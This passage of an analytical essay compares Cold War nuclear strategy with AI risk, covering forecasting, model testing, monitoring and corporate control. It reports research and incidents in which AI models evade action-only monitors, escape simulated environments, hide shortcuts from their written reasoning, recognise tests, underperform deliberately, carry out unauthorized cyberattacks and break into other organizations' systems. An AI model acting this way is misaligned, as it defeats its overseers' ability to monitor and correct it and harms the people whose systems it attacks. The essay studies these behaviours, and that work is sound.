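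Lynn Eden of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) found this explanation incomplete. According to CISAC's page on her 2004 book, *Whole World on Fire*, the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing led it to study blast closely, and experts outside the military did the same. They became very good at predicting blast and learned little about fire. Eden concludes that the government underestimated its weapons and so built far more of them than its own plans required. Her main example is a 300-kiloton bomb exploded over the Pentagon. It would set fire to about 45 to 60 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire* (2005). The cube-root rule gives about 27 square miles of blast destruction for the same bomb, even at the best altitude for blast.

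In *Whole World on Fire*, a hostile review in *Physics Today*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only bureaucratic inertia. He pointed out that no reliable method for calculating mass fires existed until the 1980s. Harold Brode (2005), who had spent decades refining blast predictions, replied in her defense in *Book Review on Fire*. He too doubted that anyone had left fire out as part of a plot, but he recalled that civil engineers had helped develop the targeting methods and that no comparable fire experts had taken part. He thought early targeting might have been different if the same effort had gone into fire.

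These positions are closer than they sound. Zimmerman himself wrote that the largest weapons are useful mainly for setting fires, and that the physicist Hans Bethe had made the point in 1950. Methods for predicting fire damage did not exist, partly because nobody had paid for them. Later, when Brode had a method that worked, the targeting agencies kept putting off using it. A vice admiral told Eden in an interview that "fire is gravy" because the attack was already devastating enough.

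The neglect of fire also delayed the discovery of what may be the worst effect of all. The arms control agency's 1975 report had looked for global damage from dust and ozone loss. It estimated that a 10,000-megaton war might destroy 30 to 70% of the ozone over the northern hemisphere, and that temperatures might fall by anything from a negligible amount to a few degrees. Smoke was not central to its discussion of the atmosphere. In 1983, 38 years after Hiroshima, a group of scientists proposed that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, absorb sunlight and stay there for years, leaving the ground dark and cold. They named this nuclear winter. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), argued in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that nuclear winter might ruin a country that launched even a successful first strike.

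Scientists still disagree about how severely a nuclear war would cool the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that they have mostly divided by employer: university researchers tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American weapons tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in new weapons has influenced their judgment. Even if it has, the uncertainty is real. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) follows the chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and trade, and each step adds uncertainty. Nobody knows, for example, how much of a modern city would burn or how quickly rain would wash out the smoke.

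### The course of a nuclear war

A war would combine all these effects with decisions by frightened people. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those analysts tried to calculate. It found that an attack on oil refineries using only ten missiles could cause immense economic damage and social disruption. It estimated that attacks aimed mainly at military forces could kill as many as 20 million people. No government could confidently predict the results of a limited attack, even if the fighting stopped there. Nobody knew how to estimate the chance that an all-out war would cause industrial civilization to collapse in the countries attacked.

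Four decades of further work have done little to change this. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found "a fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war. For some parts of the risk, analysts have only expert opinion. People who estimate the risk from AI are in much the same position.

### What developers know about an AI model

To train an AI model, developers choose the layout of an artificial neural network, the data and the training procedure. A computer then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the network better at its task. For a language model, that task is at first to predict the next piece of text. No engineer picks the value of any one parameter or decides what it is for. A bomb designer, by contrast, could explain why each component was there.

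Developers can nevertheless easily forecast one result of training, the model's loss, which is high when the model predicts text badly. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that loss falls steadily as computing power increases. It is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, a formula of the same type as the cube-root rule. A thousandfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 29%. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes an accurate forecast of that model's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI predicted its model's loss far more accurately than the designers of Castle Bravo predicted their bomb's yield.

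But loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. A physicist who knew a bomb's yield could work out the radius of blast damage, but nobody has a comparable rule for predicting from a model's loss whether it can break into a computer network or deceive a user. The same OpenAI report describes a reasoning test on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, a trend that GPT-4 reversed.

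In 2022 Wei and colleagues described many "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests, and that the underlying skill improved smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it solves about one sum in a thousand, compared with 35% of sums at 90% accuracy per digit and 90% of sums at 99%.

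This explains the jumps well, but it is only somewhat reassuring. Many dangerous tasks are like the sum, since an intruder who fails at one step of an attack may achieve nothing. Forecasting when a model could carry out such an attack would require knowing which steps the attack involves and how reliable the model will be at each.

Interpretability researchers have made some progress in understanding how models work internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached its answers. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore be wrong even when deception would serve no purpose. The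 researchers' tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A model's goals are harder to find than its method of addition. A second Anthropic-led study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This shows that inspection can find a hidden goal, at least when researchers have planted it and investigators can search the data that produced it. A goal that arose by accident might not be traceable in the training data, and a developer looking for one would not know whether one existed.

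### A weapon without a unit

Nuclear strategists could also count warheads, and a warhead's yield was a number that different countries understood in the same way. AI, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Two governments could therefore look at the same AI systems and disagree about who was ahead.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to count. Klyman and Piliero note that a large language model, like a bomb, requires finite physical inputs, in this case advanced chips. But chips alone do not determine a model's ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. A chip count therefore becomes outdated as a measure of ability even if the number of chips stays the same.

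METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has proposed something closer to a unit of ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated models by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the models complete half the time. For the best models, this time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike most tests, the measure can compare models from different years. However, the time falls to about a fifth if a model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half. Two models with the same score in software could also differ greatly in their knowledge of biology or their skill at persuasion.

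Other tests have more basic problems. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), which Rendall and his co-authors cite, reviewed 445 tests of language models. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, and many tests did not clearly define the ability, such as reasoning, that they were supposed to measure. According to Eden's history, the Air Force came to treat the damage it could calculate as the damage that counted. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating the skills that are easiest to score as the ones that matter.

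Having a unit of measurement helped less than it seems to, though. As Wohlstetter had complained, a count of bombers did not show how many would survive an attack.

### Whether AI risk is like nuclear winter

Nuclear winter, the least certain part of nuclear science, may be the best nuclear parallel for AI's effects on society. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of CISAC argue this in an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They object that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack relies on an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger and ignores what researchers learned later. In their view, AI is already setting off chains of disruption, as disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarization, and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

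Planners missed or neglected some of the ways nuclear weapons did or could do harm far from the explosion, including fallout, failed electronics and smoke. AI could likewise do much of its damage through markets, elections and institutions, where nobody can calculate the result.

Their account of AI is less convincing. They wrote in early 2024 that the trouble came from "artificial un-intelligence" while commentators waited for machine overlords. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as crucial to engineering AI itself, which is hard to reconcile with "un-intelligence". Slow damage to institutions also does not rule out a sudden loss of control, and might make one harder to handle.

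Nuclear winter is also better defined than AI existential risk. It would begin with explosions that everyone would notice and develop through physical steps that scientists can study separately. The National Academies could therefore recommend specific research, such as mapping what would burn in a city. People who study AI risk do not agree on what steps would lead to catastrophe.

Ignorance about nuclear effects mattered less to strategy than one might expect. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2023), an American research laboratory, the possibility of nuclear winter has had very little effect, if any, on US nuclear strategy. Deterrence did not depend on it, because a leader who ignored fire, fallout and smoke still had good reason not to start a war. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a nuclear attack deters partly because even its minimum consequences are certain to be enormous,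 and that doubt about how much worse they could be adds to the fear.

AI has no agreed minimum of this kind. An advanced system might cure diseases, give its owner power over rivals, or escape control and kill everyone, and experts disagree about how likely each outcome is. An optimist can treat that disagreement as a reason to go ahead, which was much harder with a hydrogen bomb.

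## Can the theories be tested before the catastrophe they describe?

The United States exploded more than a thousand nuclear devices to learn how they worked, but no government ever tested a theory of how to deter or fight a nuclear war. AI developers can experiment far more freely, running a model millions of times and studying both its behavior and its components, as long as the experiments stop short of catastrophe. But a model that behaves well in an experiment may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to do serious damage.

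### A tested weapon and an untested war

Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests*, counted 1,051 American tests between July 16, 1945 and the end of 1992. The government's own list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), also contains more than 1,000. It leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki because those bombs were dropped to end a war. The United States ran the tests to prove that a weapon worked as designed, improve designs, measure effects and check safety. In 1946 it exploded a bomb underwater among ships at Bikini Atoll to find out what the bomb would do to them. In Nevada in 1953 it used a gun to fire a nuclear shell with the same yield as the Hiroshima bomb.

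The last American nuclear test was in September 1992. Since then the weapons laboratories have kept the warheads in service by inspecting them, replacing parts and simulating explosions on computers. They can check the simulations against decades of test results, and they have kept the designs close to ones they tested.

A war plan is much harder to test than a warhead. It requires crews, radios, missiles and political leaders to work together within hours, while an enemy is attacking them. The United States tested most of these parts separately. It flew missiles without live warheads and exploded warheads on their own. A US submarine fired a missile with a live warhead only once, in May 1962. No exercise could put a retaliatory force through all of Wohlstetter's hurdles at once. Deterrence is harder still to test, because whether it worked depends on what an enemy would have done without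 the threat.

Civilians gained influence partly because the officers had no experience of nuclear war either. Alain Enthoven was a RAND economist who later ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. According to a much-repeated account, he told a general who questioned his judgment that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had. Herman Kahn asked officers who thought him unqualified how many thermonuclear wars they had fought, according to The American Conservative, which cites the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi.

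The retort removes the general's advantage without giving Enthoven one. It also goes slightly too far, since officers knew from other wars how often equipment breaks and orders go astray. The journalist Fred Kaplan later complained that the civilian strategists relied too heavily on quantitative analysis when they had very little data. Li (2016), a student thesis on the RAND strategist William Kaufmann, reports this criticism and defends Kaufmann as more realistic than some of his colleagues, but without a nuclear war it was hard to prove which strategists were realistic.

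Matias's *Strange Stability* cites Commander Michael Axel's review of Wilson's book. Axel argues more broadly that policymakers feel pressure to rely on experts' speculative forecasts when a weapon is rarely used. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, which nobody has built.

Some strategic claims were easier to check. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, Enthoven recalled that American strategy in the 1950s assumed the United States was overwhelmingly superior in nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union in conventional forces. A few people doubted the second assumption, including General Maxwell Taylor, who asked how the Soviet Union could have such a vast army without a much larger population. Analysts can investigate a question like that by counting soldiers and equipment, but they couldn't learn which threats would make a Soviet leader back down that way.

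### What war games could and could not show

RAND's analysts used games to explore what they could not observe. A single game can prove that something is possible. If two officials each wait for the other to act, or one mistakes a warning for preparation for an attack, the planners have found a weakness that might also appear in a real crisis. Schelling, who helped run games for officials, later pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opponent in a game may think of them.

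A game cannot show how likely any of this is. The players knew that nobody would die, and the people on the Soviet side were Americans guessing how Soviet leaders thought. Umpires also had to decide what happened after each move. If they believed that a limited attack would provoke only a limited reply, the game would tend to confirm that belief, even if it was wrong. RAND's two versions of the Cold War Game had produced opposite results about the use of nuclear weapons, and only a war could have shown which was closer to the truth.

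Language models can now play such games cheaply. Payne's study used 21 games, and researchers could run 21,000. The larger number would greatly reduce the effect of chance, but it would not make the models any more like the leaders they play.

### What experiments on AI can reach

This objection mostly disappears when researchers test the AI itself instead of a stand-in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The subjects it tested included cyberattack skills, chemistry and biology.

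Researchers can also repeat a situation with one detail changed. They can tell a model that it will be replaced, run it a thousand times, and compare the results with a thousand runs without that information. Historians cannot rerun the Cuban missile crisis without the naval blockade. A stored model also does not change over time, while the materials in a warhead slowly age.

Researchers can therefore test several steps in the argument for AI risk by experiment. They can check whether training produces goals that nobody intended, as it did with the AI that collected useless shields, and whether models disable oversight when they have a reason to.

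AISI has tested one of its own forecasts. In May 2026 it predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee unless somebody intervened, and it then tracked the relevant properties in new models before their release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had reported that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Cold War strategists could rarely check a forecast about their central problem within seven months.

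Monitors are programs that watch an AI agent and try to stop it before it does harm. A monitor is often another AI model, and it may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text a model writes while it works through a problem), or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes three changes in recent models. They can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. They are better at controlling what their written reasoning contains when asked to. And when researchers told them to escape from weakly protected simulated environments, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

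These results have limits. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that one leading model's rate of undetected escapes excludes the runs in which it refused to try, which were the majority. The developer had also switched off that model's safeguards. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The study shows what models can do on request, but not whether they would do it unprompted.

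*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, identifies some likely reasons why a model's written reasoning can become a less reliable guide to how it reasons. It found that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, can also increase its control over what it writes. Both are ordinary ways of improving a model, so the researchers expect written reasoning to become less reliable as models advance. If they are right, developers will find later, more capable models harder to test than current ones.

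### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A warhead explodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. This ability to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. An implausible story, invented company names or a temptation placed too conveniently may give the test away. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability.

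A system doesn't need anything like human cunning to behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognized emissions tests and turned on pollution controls that were otherwise mostly off. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but the worry with AI is that training could produce the same pattern without anyone intending it.

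*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains how this could happen. It begins with an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though the model appeared to understand its safety instructions. In training, such an agent earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still yields more reward on average than following it, after penalties, training favors breaking it.

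For example, suppose success is worth 1 and getting caught subtracts 2. The agent succeeds 60% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. If a monitor catches 20% of violations, breaking the rules is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from following them. But if more training teaches the agent to avoid the monitor, so that it gets caught only 10% of the time, breaking the rules is worth 0.7, and the training has made the agent less safe.

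Developers also train models specifically to respect safety rules. Baum argues that this may not be enough, since a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary work can learn to follow the rules only during the training. Better monitors help, in his view, but they lead to a contest that people may have to avoid losing "even once". Baum identifies an incentive but does not establish how strongly today's models respond to it.

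A training accident at Google provides some direct evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

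If those features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. An observer who relied on the written reasoning would have seen improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the underreporting. The run was small, and Google did not use it to make any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

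Developers now look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and for deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on both in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Developers can also make tests more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from ordinary use, and look for signs of evaluation awareness inside the model, though interpretability is still limited. But a realistic test of whether a model would seize power has to include what looks like a real chance to do so, and a more capable model will probably be better at spotting a fake.

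Even an honest result may not apply to the next model. An American laboratory that has exploded one warhead knows much about others of the same design. An AI developer replaces its models within months, and a new one may differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Cheng points out that an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could control its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

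### How much a clean record proves

A series of trials with no failures can be used to estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure by now, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

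| Record without a failure | Trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear peace since August 1945 | 81 years | 3.7% a year |
| A set of model tests | 1,000 runs | 0.3% a run |
| A very large set of model tests | 3 million runs | 0.0001% a run |

On these figures, AI looks much easier to test. A developer can carry out three million runs, but it would take 3,000 years without a nuclear war to bring the upper bound on its probability down to 0.1% a year. The present bound of 3.7% a year is not very comforting either, since at that constant rate a nuclear war within the next 20 years would be slightly more likely than not.

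The calculation for AI depends on the tests resembling real use. Suppose a model recognizes 950 of the 1,000 tests and behaves well in all of those, whatever it would do otherwise. Only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%. A model that misbehaved in 2% of the cases it took to be real would still pass all 1,000 tests more than a third of the time. If it recognized every test, the tests would give no upper bound. Developers do not know which bound applies because they do not know how many tests a model recognizes.

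The assumption that every year carries the same risk is weak for nuclear war. Arsenals, leaders and warning systems change, and a crisis can make one year far more dangerous than another. Suppose the chance of war was 0.1% in each of 80 years and 30% in one crisis year. The chance of no war in all 81 years would be about 65%, so the peaceful record would not be surprising. The average risk would be less than 0.5% a year, well below the upper bound. But someone who used that average to judge another such crisis would underestimate the danger by a factor of about 60.

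The record also leaves out near misses and any war so destructive that nobody survived to count the years. It only modestly supports deterrence theory. Suppose the theory implied a 0.1% chance of war each year, while its critics expected 2%. The chance of 81 peaceful years would be 92% on the first view and 19% on the second, so the record would favor the theory by a little under five to one. It would not favor the theory over the view that Soviet leaders never wanted to attack.

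### The first system that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no amount of testing can remove the central problem. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers usually learn by trial and error, and that superintelligence would not allow this. Developers can correct mistakes in a system that is too weak to take over the world, but at some point they will build one that is strong enough. Its situation will differ from that of every system they have tested, because it will be the first that could rebel successfully. Their methods will have to work the first time, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

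Nuclear weapons designers faced a smaller version of this problem. Before the first test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They could not settle the question with a small trial, so they relied on calculations, which showed that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima was also a first attempt. Its designers trusted the simple design enough to use it without a full test.

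These examples show that people can get something dangerous right the first time if they have a sound theory of it. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a trained system will behave, so the examples do not help them much. But the examples do show that the first-try argument alone does not prove that failure is certain. To support the much stronger claim in their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that current methods would very probably produce a system with the wrong goals, and that nobody will find a better method in time.

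Retaliation after a nuclear attack would also have had to work the first time. But a government that relied on deterrence hoped never to carry out its war plan, and the plan could stay untested as long as peace lasted. The companies trying to build superintelligence do intend to run the system, so unless they stop, they will eventually test the untested part of their theory.

### Whether gradual deployment can supply the missing evidence

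The usual reply is that the jump does not have to be large, because companies can release a series of AI systems, each a little more capable than the last, and fix problems as they appear. OpenAI has long called its version iterative deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar idea when they say that a dangerously literal-minded system would fail at small tasks before anyone gave it large ones. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished the claim that people must succeed on the first attempt that matters from the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier attempts. He said the two were easy to confuse and thought the second much weaker.

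Recent incidents partly support the reply that developers can learn gradually from smaller failures. After agents running on Anthropic's models broke into other organizations' systems, the company wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Real use had exposed a fault that the tests had missed, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic then added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise with a mistake in it that an agent cannot solve without going beyond the systems it has permission to attack.

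The most capable systems also reached users with a serious fault that their makers did not know about. The same fault in a much stronger system could have done far more harm. Anthropic says that it remains difficult to identify the most worrying behaviors before release, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. Some repairs also leave the fault in place. In Google's accident, the penalty mostly taught the model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. A developer who corrects only the failures that people notice may end up with a system whose remaining failures go undetected.

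Gradual deployment also requires time between steps. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, but warn that AI systems that improve other AI systems could bring it about much faster. Sceptics of rapid change answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they affect the economy. This is a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to take time, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because a developer can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, before releasing it to customers.

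It is still unclear whether weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that solutions to problems such as deepfakes and AI-assisted bioterrorism are quite different from solutions to superintelligence. That is plausible for deepfakes but less so for agents that evade monitors or break out of test environments, because those actions are early forms of the behavior he fears.

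Whether the theories can be tested in time depends largely on whether a misaligned system would wait before trying to escape. If it expected its developers to replace it within months with a model that had different goals, it might try even when the odds were poor. People would then probably see several failed attempts before one succeeded, and the gradual approach would have given them enough warning. If the system expected its successors to share its goals, it could behave well and leave the attempt to a stronger model, so a long record of good behavior would be weak evidence of safety. The attempts researchers have seen so far, many of them in artificial setups, suggest that current models are not this patient, but those results would not have revealed a model that was.

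Warnings are useful only if developers can act on them. If one company stops after a bad result, its rivals may continue. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing AI development partly because safety needs to mature faster than capabilities.

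## What changes when companies rather than states control the technology?

In the early Cold War, the US government owned every American bomb project and could halt them all with one order. Private companies own the leading American AI systems and decide what to train, when to release it and who may use it. A strategist today who persuades the government therefore still has to persuade the people who control the technology.

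### Public ownership of the bomb

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Researchers could hold some with the Commission's permission but could not own it. The Commission also owned every plant that could produce enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year.

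Private companies did much of the work in the early US nuclear program. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, but the government owned the plants and their output, and contractors could not seek other customers. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required contractors to report on their work, accept frequent inspections, follow the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules and get permission before subcontracting. The Act also revoked patents useful only for making fissionable material or weapons, though it compensated the holders.

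The law restricted all data about making weapons or producing fissionable material unless the Commission decided that it could safely be published, so nobody had to classify a document first. Anyone who passed such data on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

This arrangement made restraint fairly simple to carry out. When President Eisenhower suspended nuclear tests in 1958, no American laboratory could legally continue on its own. When President Kennedy agreed in 1963 to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, he was committing organizations that already took his orders. Under the Act, a treaty would also override any conflicting provision.

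The U.S. government later loosened public ownership of nuclear material but kept control of it. The U.S. Code (2023) provides for government control of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others". Congress added those words in 1964, according to the notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. One stated purpose of this control is to ensure that the government can "enter into and enforce agreements with nations" about nuclear material and weapons. Arms control therefore required government authority over the material, but not government ownership.

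The government was less united than this suggests. President Truman feared that officers might use the bomb too readily, so the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower onward the armed forces held nearly every weapon but needed presidential authority to use one, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Presidents could delegate that authority. The Air Force, which funded RAND, competed with the Navy for money and missions, and RAND had begun in 1946 as a project inside the military plane maker Douglas Aircraft. The defense intellectuals' patrons were therefore rivals, though they all answered to the same president.

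### AI as a commercial product

Private investors pay for frontier AI, the most capable systems, and they expect a return. Ferguson considers a case in which the largest American technology companies spend $9 trillion on AI over five years. A 10% return would require $900 billion a year in profit after energy and depreciation, which he thinks implies about $2.7 trillion in revenue. To approach that, companies have to sell their best systems widely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests models, has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top company earns.

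Some developers go further and publish a model's weights, the parameters set in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. The Atomic Energy Commission was required to take back fissionable material from users who broke its safety rules, but nobody can do that with published weights. According to the Modern War Institute article, the Trump administration supports open-weight models because it wants the world to adopt American AI rather than Chinese AI. That is a reasonable commercial aim, but nearly the opposite of nuclear nonproliferation.

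Companies also decide who gets dangerous capabilities first. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to more than 50 large organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, along with $100 million in credits. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

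OpenAI, which was not part of Glasswing, chose its own list of "critical cyber defenders" to receive its GPT-5.5 model first. A critic quoted by Ferguson called Glasswing "an Anthropic-led club rather than an industry standard". Ferguson sees Glasswing as a threat to Anthropic's rivals, disguised as a precaution. He gives no direct evidence of that motive, and it would be hard to find any, because showing Anthropic's model to the largest software users would both protect and impress them. Releasing it to everyone at once would have been more dangerous.

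Whatever its motive, Anthropic, a private company, decided whose computers to protect first. Holding back its Mythos model could not protect them for long. The company expected others to match it within six to 18 months.

### What governments can require

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to prevent states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Ferguson describes the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2 as "watered-down". The order asks some companies to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before releasing them, but they may decline. The government had planned to issue an order on May 21 but postponed it after David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, opposed it. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

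The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework for the reviews was not public, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

Later that month, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding",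 which means that nobody can enforce it in court, but it left open the option of making these steps law.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission leverage over companies that want European customers, but it cannot stop an American company from training a model in the United States and using it there for research. Ferguson doubts that European rules will have much effect when Europe has really only one AI company, Mistral, whose best model ranks far below the leaders.

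China requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to assess their security, before offering them to the public. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, which would be hard to control anyway. Chinese AI companies are often private too, and DeepSeek, one of the best known, grew out of a hedge fund. The Chinese government can put more informal pressure on these companies than an American president can on American ones, but it still has to balance control against their commercial success.

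### When the adviser works for the seller

Many of the people who know most about the dangers of advanced AI work for the companies that build it, because those companies have the models and the computers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government in July for tools to slow development if necessary. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

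Anthropic, in a passage quoted by Lawfare, has acknowledged its "peculiar position" of building a technology it considers potentially one of the most dangerous in history. It reasons that powerful AI may be coming regardless and that safety-focused companies should be among the leaders.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits who came because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, even though being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

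Under this theory, a company should therefore stay ahead of its rivals, which is roughly what an investor would recommend. The theory may still be correct, but the evidence for it is largely Amodei's own account of what recruits and rivals did.

Readers also have to judge whether the warnings are sincere. When Amodei proposed in June that the government have the power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call the frightening scenarios a marketing ploy. They could be marketing, since a product that might be dangerous also sounds powerful. But marketing is a weaker explanation for calls to slow down from employees whose shares could lose value if their company did so.

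The Cold War's advisers were also less independent than they appeared. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, the historian Benjamin Wilson says that the scientists in his book, *Strange Stability*, represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions when they advised the government, often under arrangements hidden from the public. A review of the book says that this work gave them a financial incentive to keep the arms race going.

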